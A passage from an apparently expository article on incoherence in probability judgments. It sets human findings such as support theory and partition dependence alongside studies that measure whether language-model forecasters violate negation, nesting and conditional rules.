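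Nobody seems to have fitted either theory's parameters to the answers of a current model. An easy first test would be to ask a model a hundred times, at temperature 1, for the probability of an event in which its credence is close to zero. A Bayesian sampler would give nearly the same small number each time, while a noisy counter would give many zeros and some much larger numbers. A model that had only learned how people write about unlikely events might show neither pattern.

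## Experiments that split events into parts or nest them in one another

A pull towards 50% cancels out when the probabilities of an event and its negation are added, so researchers also look for incoherence by dividing events into more than two parts or by nesting one event in another.

### Support theory

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely various causes of death were. One group gave natural causes 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%. These three estimates add up to 73%, although the three categories together cover exactly the same deaths as natural causes.

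Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

According to the theory, naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise the event's support because the list reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook.

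Suppose exactly one of three parties must win an election and each party's name has a support of 2. "The Reds don't win" should have a support of 4, the total for the Blues and the Greens, but it brings fewer possibilities to mind and has only 3. The judged chance of a Red win is then 2/(2 + 3) = 40%, and the chance of no Red win is 60%. These sum to 100%, as the formula guarantees for any event and its negation. But the other two parties also get 40% each by the same reasoning, so the three chances of winning sum to 120%. If the options are instead "the Reds" and "the Blues or the Greens", the judged chance of a Red win falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

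Costello and Watts object that unpacking alone can't explain why the probabilities people give an event and its complement sum to about 100% on average, and that Tversky and Koehler had to assume this separately. Costello and Watts's own account, in which people randomly misread their memories, predicts both this sum and the unpacking effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples, such as rare causes of death, could lower the probability people gave it. A list can apparently draw attention to weak cases as well as forgotten ones.

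### Fault trees and equal shares

People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. It covered the reasons a car might not start, and its branches included battery problems, fuel problems and, last, all other problems. People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

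With the full tree, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. The researchers then removed three branches that had received about 39% between them. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches. In another comparison, people gave a branch a larger total share when the researchers split it in two.

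Support theory can explain these results, since "all other problems" brings few particular faults to mind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) proposed instead that people start by giving every option on a list an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the list divides the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

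The effect is largest for someone who knows nothing about the question. Such a person gives "A" and "not A" a probability of 1/2 each. If the list splits "not A" into three possibilities, the same person gives A 1/4 and the other three a total of 3/4, despite having no evidence about A.

The number of options listed affects a person's answer less if they have some knowledge than if they have none. Suppose someone believes the Reds have a 70% chance of winning, but their answer gives 70% weight to that belief and 30% to an equal split among the listed options. If the list has two options, they give the Reds 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. If it names the Reds and three other parties, they give the Reds 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.57.

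The answers sum to one on both lists, so a tester can't find the fault by checking the totals alone. The tester can find it by comparing the lists, or by asking about each of the four parties in a separate yes-or-no question. The equal share is 1/2 in each of these questions, so the four answers sum to 0.7 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.3.

Unpacking, noise and a pull towards equal shares all predict an excess total when the questions are asked separately, so finding one is weak evidence for any particular theory. Testing for partition dependence requires keeping the event the same and changing the other options.

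### Exclusive outcomes in language models

Language models often give an event and its complement probabilities that don't total 100%, although that total is the part of support theory that holds most reliably in people. *OptimismBench* tested 16 models, none among today's strongest, on 60 short scenarios. In separate questions, a model might be asked how likely a student is to pass an exam and how likely the student is not to pass. The average total was above 100% for 14 models, from 104.2% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash. It was below 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 (94.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.3%). When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the models repeated it and the totals were exactly 100%.

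Most of these models give success and failure probabilities that total more than 100%, so they overstate at least one of the two. *OptimismBench* interprets this as optimism, but the total doesn't show which outcome a model overstates. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has the same 110% total as one that gives success 40% and failure 70%.

The direction of the error seems to depend partly on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training lowered the total in all five Qwen models tested and raised it in all four Llama models. For example, Qwen3-14B's total fell from 116.1% to 99.9%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 96.9% to 112.2%. (About 40% of the 70B model's replies before this training were unusable, so its first figure is less certain.) Totals before this training ranged from 66% to 116%, whereas one would expect them to be close to 100% if the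 models had simply absorbed human habits of judgment from text.

The high totals may arise because models favor whatever outcome the question names. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, provides some evidence for this. In one experiment, the researchers asked five models for the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then averaged the first with one minus the second. Averaging improved calibration for four of the five models, which the researchers take as evidence that models are overconfident in "yes".

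Such a lean would complicate any test of unpacking. If a model adds b to every answer, the total for n exclusive outcomes is too high by nb even if unpacking has no effect. GPT-5.4's average total for complements was 110%, which a lean of 5 points per question would produce. The same lean would add 30 points over six outcomes. A pull like the one in the noise theory, with error rate d, adds another (n − 2)d. The pull adds nothing when n is 2, so a tester can estimate the lean per question from complements and subtract n times that amount from the totals for longer lists.

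*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of longer lists. It used ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. Some come from prediction markets and others from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. For each question, a language model wrote related ones, including the negation and, for some questions, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur. A different model, GPT-5.1 (late 2025), then answered each question separately and could search the news.

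The researchers report the average squared gap between each total and one. Taking square roots gives a typical gap in percentage points:

| Source of question | Event and negation | Three or more exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 28 | 35 |
| Datasets | 13 | 57 |

These errors are large for a system that people might use to make decisions, and flawed questions probably explain little of them. A language model checked every set of alternatives, and the researchers found no mistakes in 50 approved sets they reviewed by hand, so the share of flawed sets is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Even if 5.8% of the sets were flawed and each put the total off by 100 percentage points, they would account for only about 0.06 of the average squared gap of 0.22.

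If every answer had an independent random error of the same size, the squared gap would grow in proportion to the number of answers. For the market questions, the squared gap is about 1.5 times as large for the longer lists as for the pairs, as independent errors would produce if the longer lists had about three outcomes. For the dataset questions, it is 20 times as large, which would require lists of about 40 outcomes. Answers to the dataset questions probably tend to err in the same direction within a list, so their errors add up.

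One would expect that pattern from unpacking or a pull towards 50%, but squared gaps don't show whether the totals were above or below 100%. The totals could be well below 100%, which would contradict both explanations. The researchers also obtained only 369 approved sets of alternatives for nearly 1,600 questions, and the questions with such sets may differ from the rest.

Prophet Arena would be less suitable for measuring such gaps because its prompts can include current market prices, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most models' forecasts generally stay close to those prices. Traders have a financial reason to remove obvious inconsistencies from prices, so a model can be nearly coherent just by staying close to the market.

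Builders of forecasting systems sometimes correct the totals. The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) keeps the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as victories by different candidates, from exceeding 100%. This is sensible, but readers can't tell from the corrected forecasts whether the model's own answers were too high.

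Few experiments directly test the other human findings. The closest work on words is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which measures whether the percentages that 19 models assign to opposite probability words add up to 100. It does not divide any event into parts. It describes a mismatch as a form of subadditivity, the usual name for the unpacking effect, but notes that opposite words involve a different mechanism.

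None of these studies removes branches from a fault tree, or splits one option on a list and leaves the others unchanged, so we can't assume that models share the human errors. A model might recall common car faults whether or not the list mentions them, and then removing branches would have little effect. It might also be more sensitive than people to the number of options. The 1978 experiment would be easy to repeat, but a tester should choose a less familiar machine than a car because the original is so well known.

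### Deadlines and thresholds

Forecasters often answer a series of questions in which each event includes the one before it. If something happens by the end of 2027, it has also happened by the end of 2028, so its probability can't fall as the deadline moves later. The probabilities for successive deadlines form a cumulative curve, and the rise between two deadlines is the chance that the event first happens between them.

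Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty a 30% chance of being signed by the end of 2027 and a 28% chance by the end of 2028. These forecasts imply that the chance of it being signed during 2028 is 28% − 30% = −2%. As with violations of the conjunction rule, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the pair, at least $0.02 on $1 tickets.

Events defined by thresholds are also nested. A candidate who wins by at least 5 points has also won by at least 1 point, so the probability of winning by the required margin can't rise as that margin grows. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance of winning by at least 1 point but less than 5.

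The simplest way to restore order is to replace neighbouring forecasts that are in the wrong order with their average. The treaty forecasts become 29% and 29%. A longer series may require repeating this step. If the forecasts for five successive deadlines are 20%, 30%, 28%, 25% and 40%, averaging the second and third gives 29% for each. The fourth is still lower, so the next step is to average the second, third and fourth, which gives 20%, 27.7%, 27.7%, 27.7% and 40%. This procedure, called isotonic regression, produces the ordered series closest to the original in squared distance.

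The averaged series is the closest ordered series to the original, so its total squared error is lower whatever happens, for the same geometric reason as with the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging reduces the error from 0.608 to 0.588 if the treaty is signed during 2028, but only from 0.1684 to 0.1682 if it is never signed.

Yuan and colleagues point out that averaging can still make a good forecast worse. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. Averaging makes both 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, averaging worsens the first forecast, which was exactly right.

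In the second case, the pair of forecasts still improves as a whole, since its squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025. The objection matters to someone who needs only the first forecast, or who added the second question just to check it. Without evidence about which forecast is more reliable, averaging is as likely to add an error to the first forecast as to remove one.

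Requiring only that probabilities not fall as the deadline moves later is also a very low standard. A forecaster who gives 40% for every deadline from next month to 2050 breaks no rule, but these forecasts imply no chance that the event will first happen between those dates.

People's forecasts often come close to this. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment by Barbara Mellers on whether the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad would fall from power. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that he would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the chance within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 15% and 24%.

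Both groups gave the longer period the higher probability, as they should, but the ordinary forecasters' answers are hard to defend. If Assad had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and 41% over six, then his chance of falling in the second three months, having survived the first, was 1/60, or less than 2%. The superforecasters' answers imply a chance of 9/85, or about 11%, reasonably close to their 15% for the first three months. Ordinary forecasters seem to have judged how precarious Assad's position was and paid little attention to the time allowed.

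### Nested forecasts from language models

The first well-known test of this kind on language models asked for quantities instead of probabilities. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote 50 questions and asked each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, the number of people who had achieved some feat, and running totals. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each question several times, told the models to reason step by step, and took the median answer.

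They scored each series by its Spearman rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years. ρ is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The violation score is (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for perfect order to 1 for complete reversal.

| Model | Average violation | Share of series above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.23 | 42.0% |
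| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 16.0% |

The threshold of 0.2 is fairly lenient. With five different forecasts, swapping two neighbours gives a score of only 0.05, while moving the last forecast to the front gives 0.5. Of the 50 series, the 8 that GPT-4 failed must therefore have been substantially out of order. The averages are less informative, because ties raise the score even when no forecast goes backwards. For example, a record that stays the same for four dates and improves at the fifth scores about 0.15 under the usual treatment of ties.

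The answers were not probabilities, but a series that goes backwards is still incoherent if each answer is the model's mean or median estimate. If one quantity can never be smaller than another, its mean and median can't be smaller either. Both models are long out of date, so the figures mainly show how much one generation of models improved on the last.

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, a more recent test, used probabilities and narrower steps. It turned each of ten ForecastBench questions into a chain of six nested events. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B were tested on these chains, ten pairs of complements and ten pairs of paraphrases. When the questions came in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios.

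Some of the reversals are large. Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. These forecasts imply a −20% chance that Russia's share lies between the two thresholds. Qwen gave Nvidia's share price a 30% chance of closing below $140 at some point in 2026 and a 60% chance of closing below $130.

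The rate of more than half is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers count any reversal, however small, between any two of the six answers. If the six events were about equally likely and each answer contained a little random error, six different answers would be in the right order only about once in 720 times. Even a good forecaster whose answers vary by a percentage point or two would often fail when the thresholds are close together.

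Yuan and colleagues measured the size of the reversals in a much larger set of 1,562 chains of nested questions. GPT-5.1's forecasts moved in the wrong direction by an average of 1.9 points per step, counting steps in the right direction as zero. This average is compatible with the high failure rate in the smaller study, though the models differ. A chain of six events has five steps, so one reversal of 10 points in every chain would give an average of 2 points and a failure rate of 100%. The same average could also come from a few serious contradictions or many trivial ones.

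Reversals may arise because a model finds different evidence for each question. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one election forecast is based mainly on party nominations and internal coalitions, and the other on the economy and the polls. Each forecast could be reasonable given its evidence. If this is the usual cause, forecasting both events again with all the evidence would be better than averaging the two forecasts, which discards useful information.

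Models break the probability rules much less often when they answer all the questions in one conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, violations across the three rules fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma. The researchers infer that models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that carries over between conversations. For nested events, though, a model can pass in one conversation just by keeping each number in order with the one before.

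These results don't show whether models neglect the length of a time window as people do. The studies record whether forecasts are in the right order or how far they fall as the deadline gets later, so a model that gave 40% for every deadline would pass both probability tests. A tester could detect this by asking in separate sessions for the chance that an event happens by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and for the first time during 2028. The third answer should equal the difference between the first two. If a model gave 40%, 40% and 15%, its deadline forecasts would be in the right order, but its third answer would exceed that difference by 15 points.

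## Consistency checks on forecasts whose outcomes are unknown

Many of the forecasts people most want are about events years away, and nobody can score them until then. The usual substitute is a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events that took place after its training data ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that backtests are hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak to the model and success may not carry over to real forecasting. Search results can leak outcomes even when the search is restricted to articles dated before the event, because websites update articles after publication (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*). Backtests are also little help with new kinds of event. Before 2020, for example, there were few past questions about pandemics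 on which to test a forecaster.

When a model outperforms people at a task, no person can grade its answers, so Fluri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that testers look for contradictions among them. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. A tester can recognize both errors without knowing the right evaluation or bail decision. The researchers' forecasting test, in which GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse over time, relies on the same idea.

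A consistency check pairs a relation among questions with a constraint on the probabilities a forecaster gives as answers. For example, if one question is the negation of another, their probabilities must sum to one. The constraint must follow from the relation however the events turn out, so the tester can apply the check without knowing any outcomes. To compare forecasters, the tester also needs a measure of violation that is zero exactly when the probabilities satisfy the constraint.

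### Ten checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* applies ten checks of this kind to yes-or-no forecasts:

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), where B is A in other words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A guarantees B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at least 0 and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
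| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most 1 and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Seven of these checks are equations, and the other three (consequence, and, or) only set limits. A forecaster whose answers vary a little at random will almost always miss an equation, but will break a limit only if the true values are close to it. A lower failure rate on the consequence check than on the negation check therefore doesn't show that a model understands consequences better than negation.

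### Where the questions came from

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, all of which resolved between May and mid-August 2024. Another 1,000 came from news articles published in July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them would nearly always be "yes". To balance the set, the researchers had GPT-4o write variants with different names, such as turning a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest into one about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan. This expanded 221 questions to 4,763. A model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, and the researchers estimate that it got fewer than 5% of them wrong.

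GPT-4o then combined these questions into sets for each check. Random combinations would often make little sense, such as whether Donald Trump will win the 2024 election and whether the men's deadlift record will fall in 2025. A language model therefore rated how sensible each combination was, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones. A model also rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. Each combined question had its own full text so that it looked like any other forecasting question, and the forecaster answered every question separately. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with 200 per check from the websites and 300 per check from the news.

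The tests covered eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most were tested twice, once giving only a number and once reasoning first. Counting two versions of GPT-4o, this makes 15 forecasters. The data exclude human forecasts by design, so there are no human failure rates for comparison.

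Some of the questions contain contradictory definitions. The one about India's harvest first defines a harvest as successful if yields reach the average of the past five years, then requires production at least 5% above that average. In another of the researchers' examples, the title specifies that SpaceX must land people on Mars before 2030, but under the detailed criteria a landing counts up to the end of December 2030. A forecaster who uses one definition for a question and the other for its negation can give two sensible probabilities that don't sum to one.

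### Profit against a market maker

The researchers measured violations of all ten rules as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading on the forecaster's probabilities. Using the same unit for every rule let them add the violations up.

This profit has no limit if the forecaster's prices never change, because the bettor can repeat the same trade forever. The researchers therefore treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading program invented by the economist Robin Hanson that raises its price for a claim as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to r earns log(r/p) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns $0.18 if the claim is true and loses $0.22 if it is false.

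Now suppose a forecaster gives a Red win the probability a and no Red win the probability b. The bettor moves the first price to some r and the second to 1 − r, so that the two are coherent. The total profit on both trades is

- log(r/a) + log(r/(1 − b)) if the Reds win;
- log((1 − r)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − r)/b) if they don't.

Raising r increases the first profit and reduces the second. The guaranteed profit is whichever is smaller, so it is largest when the two are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives a guaranteed profit of

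−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477, which sum to 0.9949, and the profit is about $0.010. The bettor earns this by moving the price of a Red win to about 0.45.

The answers 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but their square roots are 0.9387 and 0.0332, which sum to 0.9718. The profit is about $0.057, more than five times as much for the same gap. The first forecaster's answers imply that the Reds have either a 50% or a 40% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 3. The second forecaster's answers imply a chance of either 89% or 99%, or odds of about 8 to 1 or 99 to 1. If the event were a dam surviving a flood, the second forecaster would have put the risk of collapse at both 11% and 1%.

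This greater weight near 0 and 1 is a choice. A bettor who buys or sells tickets at fixed prices makes the same profit from either forecaster, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure, which fixes prices and limits the total stake, gives both pairs the same score. The logarithmic measure suits users who care about the difference between a small risk and a tiny one, but it makes averages sensitive to a few extreme answers, since the guaranteed profit is infinite if a forecaster is certain of both a claim and its negation.

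The conditional check has a similar formula, which compares P(A) × P(B given A) with the stated P(A and B). Bets on "B given A" are called off if A doesn't happen. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to A, 0.8 to B given A, and 0.6 to A and B, the product is 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the bettor's guaranteed profit is $0.041. The researchers found no manageable formula for most of the other checks. For these, a program starts at the forecaster's prices and moves them so that the bettor's profit grows equally in every possible outcome, until it can grow no further.

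A check counts as failed when the profit is at least $0.01. Forecasts of 50% for a Republican win and 60% for a Democratic win would yield roughly that profit, so they are about the mildest failure.

### A forecaster who counts simulated worlds

The second measure asks how far the answers are from what an honest but imprecise forecaster might give. Imagine someone who simulates the world n times for each question and answers with the share of simulations in which the event happens. For an event with probability p, the variance of this answer is p(1 − p)/n. The person runs new simulations for every question, so the answers to a claim and its negation won't sum to exactly one. (The forecaster with 1,000 imagined elections, by contrast, used the same ones throughout and was always coherent.)

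For a claim and its negation, the measure is the gap divided by the spread one would expect, leaving out n:

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The researchers call this the frequentist measure and count a result above 0.129 as a failure. An honest forecaster with 400 simulations per question would exceed that threshold about 1% of the time. The answers 0.5 and 0.59 just pass with a score of 0.128, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail with 0.143. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 have the same 0.1 gap as 0.5 and 0.6, but this measure also gives them a higher score, 0.303, because an honest forecaster's answers would vary less near 0 and 1.

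The number 400 sets how strict the test is. It isn't an estimate of how much any particular model's answers vary, so a model that is coherent on average could still fail either measure because of random variation.

### How often the models failed

The most detailed results are for o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The last column of the table below, worked out from the formulas, shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass.

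| Check | o1-mini's failures, website questions | o1-mini's failures, news questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | yes |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | yes |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | yes |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | yes |
| And | 24% | 23% | yes |
| Or | 48% | 48% | yes |
| But | 60% | 63% | no |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | no |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | no |
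| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | yes |

(Failures are by the profit measure.)

The first two rows show that o1-mini contradicted itself just as often when the second question only reworded the first as when it negated it. The two rates are directly comparable because the formula for paraphrases is the formula for negations with one answer subtracted from one. The negation failures therefore don't show that o1-mini had trouble with negation, since a model whose answers shift this much between wordings would fail that check about half the time even if it understood "not" perfectly.

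GPT-4o mini, by contrast, answered without reasoning and failed 43% of negations and 27% of paraphrases on news questions, so negation seems to have caused some extra trouble. It was also more coherent than o1-mini overall, with an average guaranteed profit across the ten checks of $0.03 per set, compared with $0.06 for o1-mini. Reasoning at length therefore did not make this early reasoning model more coherent.

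GPT-4o mini did worst on the three checks that a constant answer of 50% would fail. It failed 75% of the "but" sets, 88% of the conditional sets and 85% of the double conditional sets, compared with 10% to 43% on each of the other seven checks. A weaker pull towards 50% would produce a weaker version of this pattern. Such a pull cancels out in "and-or", the balanced identity that Costello and Watts used on people. It doesn't cancel out in "but", another of their identities, which GPT-4o mini failed twice as often. However, the published figures don't show whether the errors were in the direction such a pull would cause, and conjunctions tend to have low probabilities, where the profit measure is stricter.

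None of these failure rates separates random variation from persistent incoherence. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of each for a newer model, GPT-5.1. They ran their forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers. Across negations and longer lists of exclusive outcomes, averaging reduced the mean squared gap between the total probability and one by 42%. If the runs were independent, averaging ten of them would remove nine tenths of the squared gap due to random variation. Random variation would then account for a little under half of the original squared gap, and the rest would be incoherence that persisted from run to run.

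### Can coherence stand in for accuracy?

A forecaster whose forecasts contradict each other must be wrong somewhere. More ambitiously, a tester might hope to rank forecasters by coherence today and get roughly the ranking that accuracy will give years later. Since the 2024 questions had known outcomes, the researchers could check whether forecasters with larger violations also had worse (higher) Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

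| Check | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

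(Violations are by the profit measure. By the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten together are 0.85 and 0.66.)

Performance on the two conditional checks correlates most reliably with accuracy, at 0.69 or higher on both sets of questions and by both measures. By the frequentist measure, the "but" and "and" checks do slightly better on the news questions (0.77 and 0.71). Negation, the simplest check, does much worse, and on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

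Each correlation uses at most 14 forecasters. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the one around −0.36 would include zero. But many are the same model with and without reasoning, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

General ability could explain much of the relation. A stronger model tends to know more about the world and to handle conditional questions more carefully, even if neither causes the other. For comparison, the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. By the profit measure, consistency on 5,000 sets of forecasting questions predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The frequentist measure outperformed the exam by a wider margin, but with so few forecasters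 even that could be chance.

The conditional checks may also work for the less interesting reason that they detect forecasters who answer close to 50% whatever the question. Such a forecaster gets a poor Brier score on questions that are easy to predict, and fails only the conditional checks and "but", which have the three highest correlations on news questions by the profit measure. If this explains the correlations, a tester could get much the same information by measuring how far a model's forecasts are from 50% on average, without writing any related questions. The researchers have published all the forecasts, so this would be easy to try.

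The researchers excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, from the correlations. They expected very bad forecasters to be incoherent too, which would have inflated the result. This was cautious, but a tester with questions about 2040 can't make the same exclusion, because it requires knowing the outcomes. The tester's pool would include forecasters of any quality, including some who are confident, coherent and wrong. The constant 50% forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, and the dogmatist who is certain of a Red win can pass all ten.

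Flawed questions could distort the ranking as well. If the two questions in a set differ in a detail of their definitions, a model that accounts for the difference will give different probabilities and fail, while a model that relies only on the titles will pass. This could contribute to the negative correlation for negation on news questions, though nobody has tested it. Better question writers seem to have reduced the problem since. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for Yuan and colleagues, a second model rejected 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains of nested events, and 35 of 404 lists of exclusive outcomes. The lists are harder to write because they must cover every possible outcome.

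The best evidence of a link between consistency and accuracy would come from changing one and measuring the other. In tests of ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts forecasts to make them agree, greater consistency on a check did not reliably bring greater accuracy. Another option is to test whether a single model is less accurate on the questions where its answers conflict, which would hold general ability fixed. The paper that tested ArbitrageForecaster describes a way to generate related questions around a single forecast for this purpose.

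The evidence so far supports using consistency checks to find bad forecasts more than to choose between good forecasters. If a model gives an event 89% and its negation 1%, at least one of those probabilities needs rechecking, whatever the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models. But a slightly lower average violation is a weak reason to trust one strong model over another.

### The questions for 2028

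The researchers also used GPT-4o to write 900 questions whose outcomes were unknown as of 1 October 2024 and due by 2028. One asks whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. From the 900, the researchers made 300 sets of questions for each of the ten checks.

The first forecaster tested was GPT-4o, which reasoned before each answer. It failed 66% of the conditional sets, 49% of the negations, 37% of the paraphrases and 7% of the consequences. The average guaranteed profit over all ten checks was $0.029.

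A benchmark without an answer key has the advantage that a model trained on its questions can't memorise the outcomes from them, as it could with an ordinary exam. The model could still learn to answer these questions consistently, so the researchers suggest keeping part of any future set secret. They describe the results as the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability, with many caveats. One caveat is that the evidence linking coherence to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few months. The link may be different for longer-term forecasts, because forecasting next month's vote depends largely on current news, while forecasting 2028 depends more on base rates and on judging how fast things change.

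Chandak and colleagues later used the same sets to test how training for accuracy affects coherence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, on about 52,000 questions taken from the news, such as which US state would be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. The model had to give an answer and its probability, and the training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated probabilities but not consistency.

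| Check on the 2028 questions | Profit before training | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|
| And | $0.016 | $0.004 |
| Conditional | $0.039 | $0.033 |
| Double conditional | $0.036 | $0.035 |
| Expected evidence | $0.041 | $0.034 |
| Negation | $0.043 | $0.063 |
| All ten together | $0.031 | $0.026 |

Accuracy and coherence improved together, as expected if both depend on a better picture of the world. The gain in coherence was smaller than the "large improvements" that Chandak and colleagues report. Overall profit fell by 15%, and the frequentist measure fell by only 4%, from 0.172 to 0.165. The result on negation, the most basic check, got 46% worse. A tester who used only that check would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, a risk the 2024 news questions also suggested.

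Before its training, the small model was about as coherent on these sets as GPT-4o had been a year earlier. The small model scored 0.031 on the profit measure and GPT-4o scored 0.029, while both scored 0.172 on the other measure. The comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed.

GPT-5.1's results also show the risk of relying on a single check. Its probabilities for an event and its negation missed a total of 1 by about twice as much on market questions as on dataset questions, yet Yuan and colleagues report a slightly better Brier score on the market questions, 0.145 against 0.158. Of the coherence errors, only those on longer lists of exclusive outcomes were also lower on the market questions. These results don't refute the link between coherence and accuracy across forecasters, because some questions are harder to forecast than others. But a tester shouldn't use negation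 errors to decide which topics a model knows best.

Models look more consistent on Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on Kalshi markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* includes two consistency scores that can be computed before the questions resolve, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Most of the models did very well on both, which the researchers attribute to mature logical reasoning. However, the outcomes in such a chain belong to the same event, and a model that sees them listed together has an easier test than in the ten checks, where it answers each question separately.

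No published study seems to have applied the ten checks to today's leading models. From January 2028, most of the 900 questions will have answers, and testers will be able to see whether the forecasters that were more coherent beforehand were also more accurate over several years. That comparison needs many more forecasters than the three described here, and they have to record their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so there is good reason to apply the checks to today's models soon.

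## Betting audits that test a whole set of forecasts at once

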